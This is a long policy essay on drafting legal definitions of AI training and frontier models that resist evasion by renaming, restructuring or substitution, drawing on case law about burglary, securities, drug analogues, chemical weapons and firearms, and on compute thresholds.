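# Drafting legal definitions of AI activities that resist evasion by relabelling

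## What a legal definition does and how relabelling defeats it

A legal definition fixes what a word means in a particular law. Laws on artificial intelligence depend heavily on definitions, because their key words ("training", "model", "frontier") come from engineering, where usage is loose and changes quickly. Relabelling means escaping a legal category by renaming an activity, restructuring it, or substituting a different technique with the same effect.

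Suppose a statute requires a safety report from anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations "in training an AI model", but does not define "training". A company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main stage of building a model, then another 2 × 10²⁵ on a last stage that makes the model better at programming. It calls this last stage "optimisation" in its internal documents. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but the company counts only the main stage and files no report. The word "optimisation" is accurate, because training is mathematically an optimisation problem and engineers call the algorithm that adjusts a model during training an optimiser. Whether the company broke the law depends on what "training" means, and nothing in the statute settles that.

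### The technical vocabulary

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes to define an AI model as trained parameters and an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that an input passes through. It proposes to define an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the part of it that computes the replies. The paper's review of academic and official documents found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", so a drafter who needs the narrower term has fewer existing definitions to borrow from.

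The trained parameters, which engineers also call weights, are numbers, often many billions of them, that together with the architecture determine what the model outputs. A training run sets or changes the weights by computation. For a language model, it usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Inference uses a finished model to produce an answer and normally leaves the weights unchanged.

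A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Laws that set a compute threshold count the total number of these steps in training, so 10²⁶ FLOP is an amount of computation rather than a speed.

Even specialists use terms such as "fine-tuning" differently. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes fine-tuning as training the last layer of a neural network, whereas developers of language models often adjust all the layers. A statute that used the term without defining it would leave unclear which meaning applied.

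### Statutory and regulatory definitions

When a statute defines a term, courts normally apply that definition instead of the term's ordinary meaning, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Burgess v. United States* (2008). Federal law doubled a ten-year minimum sentence for drug offenders who already had a conviction for a "felony drug offense". Keith Burgess had a South Carolina conviction for possessing cocaine, which carried up to two years in prison but which the state classed as a misdemeanour rather than a felony. The Court held unanimously that the conviction counted because the federal definition covered drug offences punishable by more than one year's imprisonment. The 1988 version of the definition had depended on whether the state called the offence a felony, but in 1994 Congress replaced that test with the length of the possible sentence.

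Legislatures enact statutory definitions, and agencies write regulatory ones, usually under powers that a statute gives them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, agencies can act faster and know the subject better, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and faces fewer kinds of legal challenge. A regulatory definition can clarify the statute but generally cannot override it. Changing a regulatory definition can still take several months to several years, because a US agency must usually publish the proposed change, take public comments and respond to them.

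Lawmakers have differed in how much of a definition they leave to agencies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, broadly described dangerous models and left the Department of Commerce to write the technical conditions. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but it fixed a cost floor of $100 million in the statute. California then enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under that law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of "frontier model" once a year, but only the legislature can make them.

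An agency that defines a word without clear permission risks having a court reject the definition. The US Department of Energy had power to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 it issued a rule that treated motors of up to three horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge today would be freer to side with the manufacturers. In the invented case, an agency rule that "training" covers optimisation would face the same challenge unless the legislature had expressly told the agency to define the word. Even express permission may be too narrow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a power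 to update the number of operations might not allow an agency to consider something other than operations.

### "Means" and "includes"

A drafter who defines a term by a list has to choose between "means" and "includes". Under the convention in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), "X means A, B, and C" limits X to those items, while "X includes A, B, and C" leaves room for others. The Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Burgess*. If the invented statute had read "training means pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning", the company would argue that optimisation is a fourth activity outside the definition, and the closed list would support that argument. "Includes" would remove the argument, but a court would still have to decide whether optimisation is similar enough to the listed items.

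Courts can read a definition strictly when punishment is at stake. A federal law made it a crime to transport stolen motor vehicles, which it defined to include "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Statutory Interpretation*, the Supreme Court held that the definition did not cover an aeroplane, because in everyday speech "vehicle" means something that moves on land.

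Drafters often write "includes, but is not limited to" as a precaution. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel calls the extra words redundant and warns that using them in some places could lead a court to read "includes" as limiting where they are absent. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to statutory revision* (2013) addresses this problem by making "includes" illustrative throughout the state's code. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, California drafters should never write "means and includes", which makes a list both exhaustive and open-ended.

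A definition can still use the two verbs for different purposes in separate clauses. In SB 53 a frontier model "means" a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under a further paragraph, the count "shall include" the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The company's extra 2 × 10²⁵ operations therefore count, whatever its documents call them, as long as the last stage materially modified the model.

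### Renaming, restructuring and substitution

Renaming an activity changes its description but not the activity itself. The optimisation stage is a clear example. Yew and colleagues, who study conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, describe another under the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts models that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research, which gives firms a reason to label commercial work as research. Most of their AI examples are predictions, because the Act is new and they found little documentation of firms behaving this way.

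Restructuring changes who does the work, where they do it, or how many pieces it is split into. The invented company could have a sister firm run the last stage, so that neither firm passes 10²⁶ operations. It could also move the work abroad. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether copyright law applies to training outside the EU.

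Substitution means using a different technique to get the same effect. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". An AI developer could distil a large model into a smaller one that performs nearly as well but whose own training stays under the threshold. Similarly, after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions there as the A800 and H800, until a new rule stopped those sales too a year later.

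A functional definition defines a thing by what it does or is for. The invented statute might say that "training means any computation that sets or changes the weights of a model". The 1994 amendment in *Burgess* takes the same approach, as does the definition of burglary that the Supreme Court adopted in 1990 to avoid relying on the states' differing labels. Renaming the optimisation stage does not evade the training definition, because an inspector can compare the weights to see whether they changed. Definitions based on purpose are weaker, since the name a firm gives its product is evidence of what the product is for. For example, many AI systems for education count as high-risk under the AI Act, and Yew and colleagues expect some firms to present such a system as a general-purpose model that happens to have educational uses.

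Developers can still evade a functional definition by restructuring their work. If a developer splits a training run in two, both halves change weights and so count as training, but each can fall below the computing-power threshold. Only a rule that adds the pieces together covers them. SB 53 adds up the successive stages that one developer carries out. It also includes a developer's affiliates (companies under common control) when measuring revenue, but it has no equivalent provision for computing power, so it is arguable whether a stage performed by a sister firm counts toward the total.

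When a business substitutes one technique for another, whether a definition still applies depends on how broadly the drafter describes the function. Yew and colleagues suggest that a business adapting someone else's model might steer it with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, in order to deny that it made a "substantial modification". Prompts don't change the model's weights, so a definition based on changes to weights would not cover them. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" more broadly, as modifying a covered model's capabilities "by any means, including, but not limited to, fine-tuning". That arguably covers prompting, but it arguably also covers an office worker who writes a careful set of instructions, whom few people would want to regulate.

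Distillation escapes for a different reason, which is the threshold. It changes the smaller model's weights, so it counts as training under the functional wording, but the run uses too few operations to reach the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a related worry about the AI Act, that overly specific rules could become a trap if progress no longer comes mainly from ever larger pretraining runs.

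### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that the law does not aim at, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that the law does aim at. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, takes these terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and applies them to H. L. A. Hart's imaginary rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the rule is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it needlessly bans vehicles that emit none, and if it is meant to keep out loud music, it misses loudspeakers carried in by hand. Some misfit is worth accepting when it makes a rule easier to apply. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than "drive safely".

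Other definitions fit so badly that the whole law fails. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording devices, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The Rio, an early MP3 player, copied music only from hard drives, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to it. The Act was obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars used a definition that was too broad. It also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

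Most definitions rest on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the risk. Widening the proxy to catch more harmful cases therefore tends to bring in harmless ones, and narrowing it to spare harmless cases tends to let out harmful ones. The drafts of SB 1047 did both within months. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, *or* with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to match the performance of such a model in 2024. The second test was meant to catch efficient future models. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped that test and required more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. The cost threshold would have spared small developers as computing grew cheaper, but it would also have excluded any dangerous model that cost less to train.

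A proxy can also become outdated, so that it covers things it shouldn't and misses things it should cover. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its millions of theoretical operations per second. The government raised the threshold from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by the end of 2000 because ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding it. Meanwhile, buyers learned to link uncontrolled computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls used this measure until 2006.

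### The parts of a criminal offence

A definition that fits its target poorly does more harm when the penalty is prison, and a criminal definition has more parts to get right. Lawyers divide an offence into conduct (what the accused did), circumstances (facts that must exist at the time), a mental element (what the accused knew, intended or disregarded) and, for some offences, a result (what the conduct brought about).

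One provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains all four elements. It punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Accessing is the conduct, the lack of authorisation and the computer's protected status are circumstances, obtaining information is the result, and "intentionally" supplies the mental element. The authorisation circumstance caused problems because, read literally, "without authorization" and its companion phrase, "exceeds authorized access", covered people who broke a website's terms of service. Prosecutors charged some of them before the courts interpreted the phrases more narrowly.

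Existing AI statutes contain definitions that resemble criminal offences but do not create them. The first kind of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The definition includes conduct, circumstance and result but no mental element, because it triggers the developer's duty to report, which is backed by civil penalties. A drafter who copied it into a criminal code would have to decide what the intruder must have known or intended.

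Suppose the legislature in the invented case made it a crime to "knowingly train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence". Training is the conduct, the number of operations and the missing licence are circumstances, knowledge is the mental element, and no result is required. Because the company chose the word "optimisation", its lawyers can deny that the activity was training, and its engineers can claim they didn't know the total had exceeded the limit, since the firm's accounts recorded only the first stage.

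## How other laws define conduct by what it does

People evaded legal definitions long before AI, and drafters in other fields have several ways to prevent it. A law can define conduct by its elements, its economic substance, its similarity to something already banned, its purpose, or the mechanism that produces the result. Courts and, for chemical weapons, a treaty body have applied all of these approaches to people with strong reasons to evade them.

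### Elements: burglary

US federal law sets a minimum of 15 years in prison for a felon who possesses a gun and has three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The law lists burglary as a violent felony. The 1984 version defined burglary because states label offences so differently that, according to a Senate report, guilty people might escape punishment on a technicality. Congress rewrote the law in 1986 and left out the definition, apparently by accident.

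Arthur Taylor pleaded guilty in Missouri in 1988 to possessing a gun as a felon, but disputed that his two earlier convictions for second-degree burglary were violent felonies. A federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that burglary meant whatever a state called burglary. In *Taylor v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected that reading because it would give people different sentences for identical conduct. Michigan had no offence named burglary and prosecuted break-ins as "breaking and entering", while California's burglary law covered even shoplifting and theft from a locked, empty car.

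The Court therefore needed one meaning for the whole country. The oldest option was the common-law definition, breaking into a home at night to commit a felony, which nearly every state still punished as burglary. But most states had extended the offence to daytime entries, other buildings and lesser crimes, so few modern burglaries would have met the old definition. It would have covered an unarmed night-time break-in at an empty house but not an armed daytime raid on an occupied shop. Taylor proposed counting only especially dangerous burglaries. The Court replied that the law already covered any crime with a serious risk of injury, so the word "burglary" would have added nothing on his reading.

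The Court instead adopted the meaning that most states' criminal codes now gave to "burglary". It drew each part of the definition from a standard criminal law treatise that had surveyed those codes. Modern statutes generally required entry without permission, typically described the place as a "building" or "structure", and mostly accepted an intent to commit any crime. The Court therefore defined generic burglary as entering or staying in a building or other structure, without any right to be there, with the intent to commit a crime. This was almost the same as the definition that had dropped out of the federal statute in 1986.

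A state conviction counts, "regardless of its exact definition or label", if the state's offence substantially corresponds to the generic one. The sentencing judge compares the elements of the two offences and normally does not look into what the defendant did. Missouri had seven second-degree burglary statutes when Taylor was convicted, and one of them covered tents, boats and railway cars. The Court sent the case back because the record did not show which of them he was convicted under.

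The method was later tested on a conviction from Michigan, the state without a burglary offence. Jamar Quarles had been convicted there of "third-degree home invasion", which a person commits by entering a home without permission and committing a misdemeanour at any time while inside. He argued that staying in a building unlawfully is burglary only if the person already intends a crime when the unlawful stay begins. In *Quarles v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court again looked at the states' laws. Appeal courts in five states had decided the point by 1986, and all five accepted intent formed later. By 2019 at least 18 states took that view and three appeared to disagree. The Court held unanimously that home invasion substantially corresponded to burglary, and it cautioned judges against relying on modest differences in a state's wording. It had used the same approach in *United States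 v. Stitt* (2018) to include vehicles adapted or customarily used for sleeping, because most state burglary laws covered them in 1986.

Justice Thomas described a drawback of this method in *Quarles*. If a state's offence is broader than the generic one, convictions under it generally do not count, even when the defendant plainly broke into a house. Breadth at the margins of a definition can therefore exclude clear cases as well as doubtful ones.

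A drafter can copy both the rule that labels do not matter and the Court's method of choosing the elements. The Court used what most current codes required, which was wider than what all of them agreed on. That method works only where many codes already exist, and few laws yet define AI terms. A statute can still list its own elements, as the functional definition of training does, which depends on changes to a model's weights.

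### Economic substance: citrus groves

Comparing elements works less well when a business divides one deal into several that each look ordinary. The US Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register most securities before offering them to the public. It defines "security" using the word "means" and a long list, but one item, "investment contract", is open-ended, and Congress did not define it.

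The W. J. Howey Company owned large citrus groves in Florida and sold strips of them to the public. Most buyers lived outside the state and knew nothing about growing fruit, and many were guests at a hotel the company owned beside the groves. Over about two years, 31 of the 42 buyers bought less than five acres each. Their average was 1.33 acres, and an acre was a single row of 48 trees. A sister company offered buyers a ten-year contract to tend the trees and sell the crop. Those who signed it received a deed to their strip but could not enter it to market the fruit without the company's consent. The companies pooled the harvest, paid each owner a share of the profits, and told buyers to expect about 10% a year.

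In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), the Supreme Court majority treated a sale of land and a separate contract to manage it as one transaction, which two lower courts had declined to do. It held that an investment contract exists when a person puts money into a common enterprise and expects profits solely from other people's efforts. The Court took this test from state courts, which had applied it to a variety of schemes under state securities laws. A scheme can meet the test even if the investor holds a deed instead of a share certificate and the land itself is valuable. Howey had offered investment contracts and should have registered them. Nine of the 51 buyers had declined the management contract, but that did not help the company, because the Securities Act also regulates offers.

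Justice Frankfurter dissented, pointing out that every buyer had inspected the land and that nobody had to hire the sister company. He wrote that other sellers might use a similar arrangement to evade the Act, but that this did not make Howey's evasive, and that Congress had not meant to regulate every innocent deal that resembled a dishonest one. His objection applies to any test of substance. The majority never found that Howey was trying to avoid registration, so the test also covers people who arranged their affairs honestly.

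Later promoters looked for gaps in the elements. One scheme required its investors to recruit new customers, so that their profits did not come "solely" from the efforts of others. In *SEC v. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises* (1973), a federal appeals court asked whether other people's efforts were the significant ones, rather than reading the word literally. Another company sold payphones to investors and leased them back for a fixed monthly payment, then argued that a fixed payment was not a profit. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department quoted an earlier ruling that the securities laws cover investments "by whatever name they are called". The Court held in *SEC v. Edwards* (2004) that fixed returns count as profits.

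Because of this flexibility, businesses cannot always tell in advance whether the definition covers what they do. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that a company's sales of digital tokens to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not investment contracts. Later that month another judge on the same court declined to follow her reasoning in a similar case.

*Howey* is useful against restructuring, such as giving the last stage of a training run to a sister firm. A definition that covered "a contract, transaction or scheme" would let a court treat both firms' work as one project. To address Frankfurter's objection, the definition could also require some sign that the parts belong together, such as common control or a shared plan. Otherwise it could combine the work of firms that have little to do with each other.

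### Similarity and effect: new drugs

Drug laws traditionally list banned substances by name, so a chemist can avoid the ban by changing a few atoms in a molecule. In the early 1980s, underground laboratories in the United States sold unlisted variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act.

The Act treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a drug on the strictest list. Most courts have required an analogue to have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists. They also require that it have a similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, or that the defendant claimed or intended that it would. The text joins these conditions with "or", but if effect alone were enough, the definition could cover alcohol and caffeine.

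Chemists have no agreed measure of when two structures are substantially similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET and dismissed the charges, because experts disagreed about whether its structure resembled that of the listed drugs. Other courts have generally upheld the Act, but a jury has to decide the question again in each trial, so one conviction does not settle a substance's status for the next defendant. Prosecutors must also prove what the defendant knew about the substance.

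Sellers soon exploited the words "intended for human consumption" by packaging stimulants as "bath salts" or "plant food" and printing "not for human consumption" on the packets. In 2018 Congress amended the Act so that such a label alone is not enough to prove that the seller did not intend people to consume the product. A court may also consider how the seller marketed the product, whether it is useful for its stated purpose, and whether it costs far more than the product it is sold as.

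Analogue prosecutions were too slow to keep up with fentanyl. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, which it defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule. Congress made the class ban permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. Such class definitions are easier to apply than a similarity test because a chemist can check a molecule against the rule, but they don't cover opioids with unrelated structures.

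The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines a psychoactive substance as anything that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, whether or not it resembles a listed substance. This definition includes coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, along with alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and the drugs that older legislation already controls. It prohibits production, supply and import, but not possession for personal use outside prisons and similar institutions. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned in 2015 that nobody could list every harmless substance that ought to be exempt.

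The Home Office's own review in 2018 found that the Act had largely ended the open sale of "legal highs" in shops. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall the Act caused. The review also found that some of the trade had moved to street dealers and that homeless people and prisoners were still using synthetic cannabinoids.

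Because the definition left out chemical structure, defendants argued about the exemptions and about how a substance produced its effect. Two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in August 2017 because hospitals use the gas as an anaesthetic and medicines are exempt. The Court of Appeal then held in *R v Chapman* (2017) that canisters sold for recreational use were not medicines. The Advisory Council had advised that "poppers" fell outside the Act because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The Court of Appeal put that advice in doubt in *R v Rochester* (2018) when it held that an indirect effect can be enough.

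A drafter who defines a dangerous AI model as one "substantially similar" to a listed model should expect experts to disagree in every case about what makes two models similar, as they did in *Forbes*. The British approach avoids this problem but depends on well-written exemptions. The 2018 US amendment is worth copying under either approach because it lets a court consider the label without being bound by it.

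### Purpose: chemical weapons

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, and manufacturers also use it in inks. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, disinfects drinking water. A treaty that banned such chemicals outright would shut down much of the chemical industry. It could instead ban only a list of weapons, but the list would not cover weapons invented later.

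The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, defines chemical weapons using the general purpose criterion. All toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production, so the definition covers a new compound with these effects as soon as somebody makes it.

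The Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that have more peaceful uses and are subject to lighter rules. Leaving a chemical off the schedules exempts it from routine checks but not from the ban.

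Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, investigated attacks on Syrian villages in 2014, it still treated the use of chlorine as the use of a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was also unlisted at the time. The member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first change to the schedules, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

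The Chemical Weapons Convention's exceptions for permitted purposes let some uses escape its ban. Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage crisis, and more than a hundred hostages died. Whether this fell under the exception for law enforcement was disputed for years. In 2021 the member states voted that using aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with that exception.

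The criterion also proved too broad when Congress wrote it into criminal law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. Read literally, the definition covered her conduct because her purpose was not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover a local assault of this kind. Three justices thought the text plainly did cover it, but agreed on other grounds that Bond should win.

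The most useful part of the Convention for an AI law is its separation of the prohibition from the lists. A legislature could prohibit conduct by its purpose and use a measurable threshold, such as training compute, only to decide who must report and submit to inspection. A developer that stayed below the threshold would avoid those duties but still be bound by the prohibition. The condition on types and quantities also helps with false claims about purpose. A state that has tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient but no industry that uses it cannot justify the stockpile just by claiming a peaceful purpose. A regulator could likewise compare a developer's claim that a project is research with the project's size and with who uses the results.

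### Mechanism: machine guns and kits

The US National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. A semi-automatic rifle reloads itself but fires only one shot each time the trigger moves. A bump stock narrows this difference by making the rifle fire rapidly. The stock slides, so recoil pushes the gun back from the shooter's trigger finger, and the shooter's other hand pushes it forward again. Each time the gun moves forward, the trigger hits the stationary finger and the rifle fires another shot.

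The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a crowd, killing 58 people and wounding over 500. Bills to ban bump stocks failed in Congress. In 2018 the ATF issued a rule classifying bump stocks as machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued to challenge the rule.

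Cargill won by six votes to three in the Supreme Court (*Garland v. Cargill*, 2024). Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a "function of the trigger" is the physical movement that fires the gun. The trigger of a rifle with a bump stock must move back and reset before every shot, so each shot is a separate function. The majority added that the gun does not fire "automatically" either, since the shooter must keep pushing it forward. Thomas wrote that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but had chosen to define them by the trigger. Justice Alito agreed, although he had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said that Congress could amend the law.

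Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the text already covered bump stocks. In her view, a trigger's function is what it lets the shooter do, so a "single function" is one act that starts the gun firing. She cited the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934 and treated it as equivalent to "a single pull of the trigger", and the reports of both houses, which also used "single pull". Congress chose the broader word "function", she argued, because some machine guns had a button instead of a lever. She also pointed out that a machine gun such as the M16 needs continuous pressure on the trigger, just as a rifle with a bump stock needs it on the front grip. An ordinary shooter can fire about 60 rounds a minute with a semi-automatic rifle, and a professional up to 180. A rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800, and an M16 fires 700 to 950. One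 manufacturer advertised its bump stocks as the closest legal thing to a fully automatic weapon.

The majority answered that a practised shooter can bump-fire an ordinary rifle by hand, and that everyone agreed an ordinary rifle was not a machine gun. Sotomayor replied that this takes strength and skill that a bump stock makes unnecessary. Three justices and several lower-court judges accepted her reading or something close to it, so the 1934 wording could have been read to cover bump stocks. But "function" can refer to the movement of a part or to the result for the user, and the drafters did not say which they meant. A definition by rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but Congress would have had to choose a number, and manufacturers could have designed weapons to fire just below it.

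A differently worded gun law held up better the following year. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that will, "is designed to" or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. It specifically includes starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events. Companies later began selling kits that buyers could assemble into guns at home, without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated some kits as firearms.

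The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch gave the example of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which someone who had never seen it before turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. He reasoned that people often use the name of a man-made object for an unfinished version, as when someone calls a flat-packed table from IKEA a table. He used the starter gun to measure what "readily" means. The statute counts a starter gun as a weapon even before it is converted to fire bullets, which a person without special knowledge can do in less than an hour, so a kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment must count too.

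Justices Gorsuch, Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett voted against the ATF in *Cargill* and for it in *VanDerStok*, which suggests that the wording of the law mattered more than their attitude to guns or to the agency. The ATF also had an easier case in *VanDerStok*, because the challengers claimed that the law could never cover a kit, so one clear example was enough to defeat them. The Court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the law, and it compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap.

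A drafter can reduce that uncertainty by naming a borderline case that counts, as the Gun Control Act does with the starter gun. An AI law covering models that a developer could "readily" modify to do something dangerous could name one such case and state the time, skill and equipment that the modification takes. The lesson of *Cargill* is to avoid defining an activity by one step in today's technique when the same result can be reached another way, and to say whether "function" means the process or the outcome.

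Definitions that resist evasion usually leave more for a court or an expert to decide later. The trigger test in the US definition of a machine gun looked precise, but it did not cover bump stocks, and people still argued for years about what it meant.

| Method | What it stops | What still escapes | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements (*Taylor*, *Quarles*) | Renaming, and differences in local labels | Conduct that lacks one element; convictions under state laws broader than the generic offence | Low once a court has settled the elements, though disputes continue at the edges |
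| Economic substance (*Howey*) | Splitting one deal into several ordinary contracts | Schemes that genuinely lack an element, such as a common enterprise | High, because the answer depends on the whole arrangement and judges can disagree |
| Similarity or effect (US analogue law, UK Psychoactive Substances Act) | Small changes to a banned substance; under the UK Act, any new substance with the effect | In the US, drugs with a new structure; in the UK, substances that fit an exemption | High in the US, where experts dispute similarity; moderate in the UK, where disputes concern exemptions and indirect effects |
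| Purpose (Chemical Weapons Convention) | New and unlisted chemicals, and misuse of ordinary ones | Harmful uses that fit a permitted purpose; false claims of purpose that quantities do not expose | Moderate for industry, which can consult the schedules; high in a criminal law, as in *Bond* |
| Mechanism (*Cargill*) | Devices that work in the way the definition describes | Devices that reach the same result in another way | Low for familiar devices, but high for new ones until a court rules |

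## Choosing the measure that puts a model or developer in scope

A law on advanced AI usually targets a few large developers, so it needs a test that separates them from everyone else who builds or uses models. Most current laws count training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A drafter can also use training cost, the model's capabilities, the developer's revenue or spending, how people use the model, or a list of names.

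### Training compute

A compute threshold rests on the assumptions that more training computation makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The link between compute and capability is fairly strong. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its compute, size and training data grow, but particular skills can appear abruptly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model, early models scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, but for a dangerous skill, whether the model fully succeeds may be what matters.

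Capability is a loose proxy for risk, because a strong model behind strict access controls may do less harm than a weaker one that anyone can download. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a definition built on a proxy for a proxy can easily diverge from its purpose.

Lawmakers still favour compute, largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, engineers multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with the data centre's records can check the figure afterwards from the hardware, without relying on the developer's own count. If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform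 about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by leaving some stages out of the count, since engineers have no agreed standard for what to include. It can also stay below the threshold without undercounting, by using better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve four times in three years, for example from 10²⁶ operations to about 6 × 10²⁴.

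More developers can afford very large training runs. Mondaq's *California’s New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* reports a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss efficient frontier models while covering a growing number of large models behind the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

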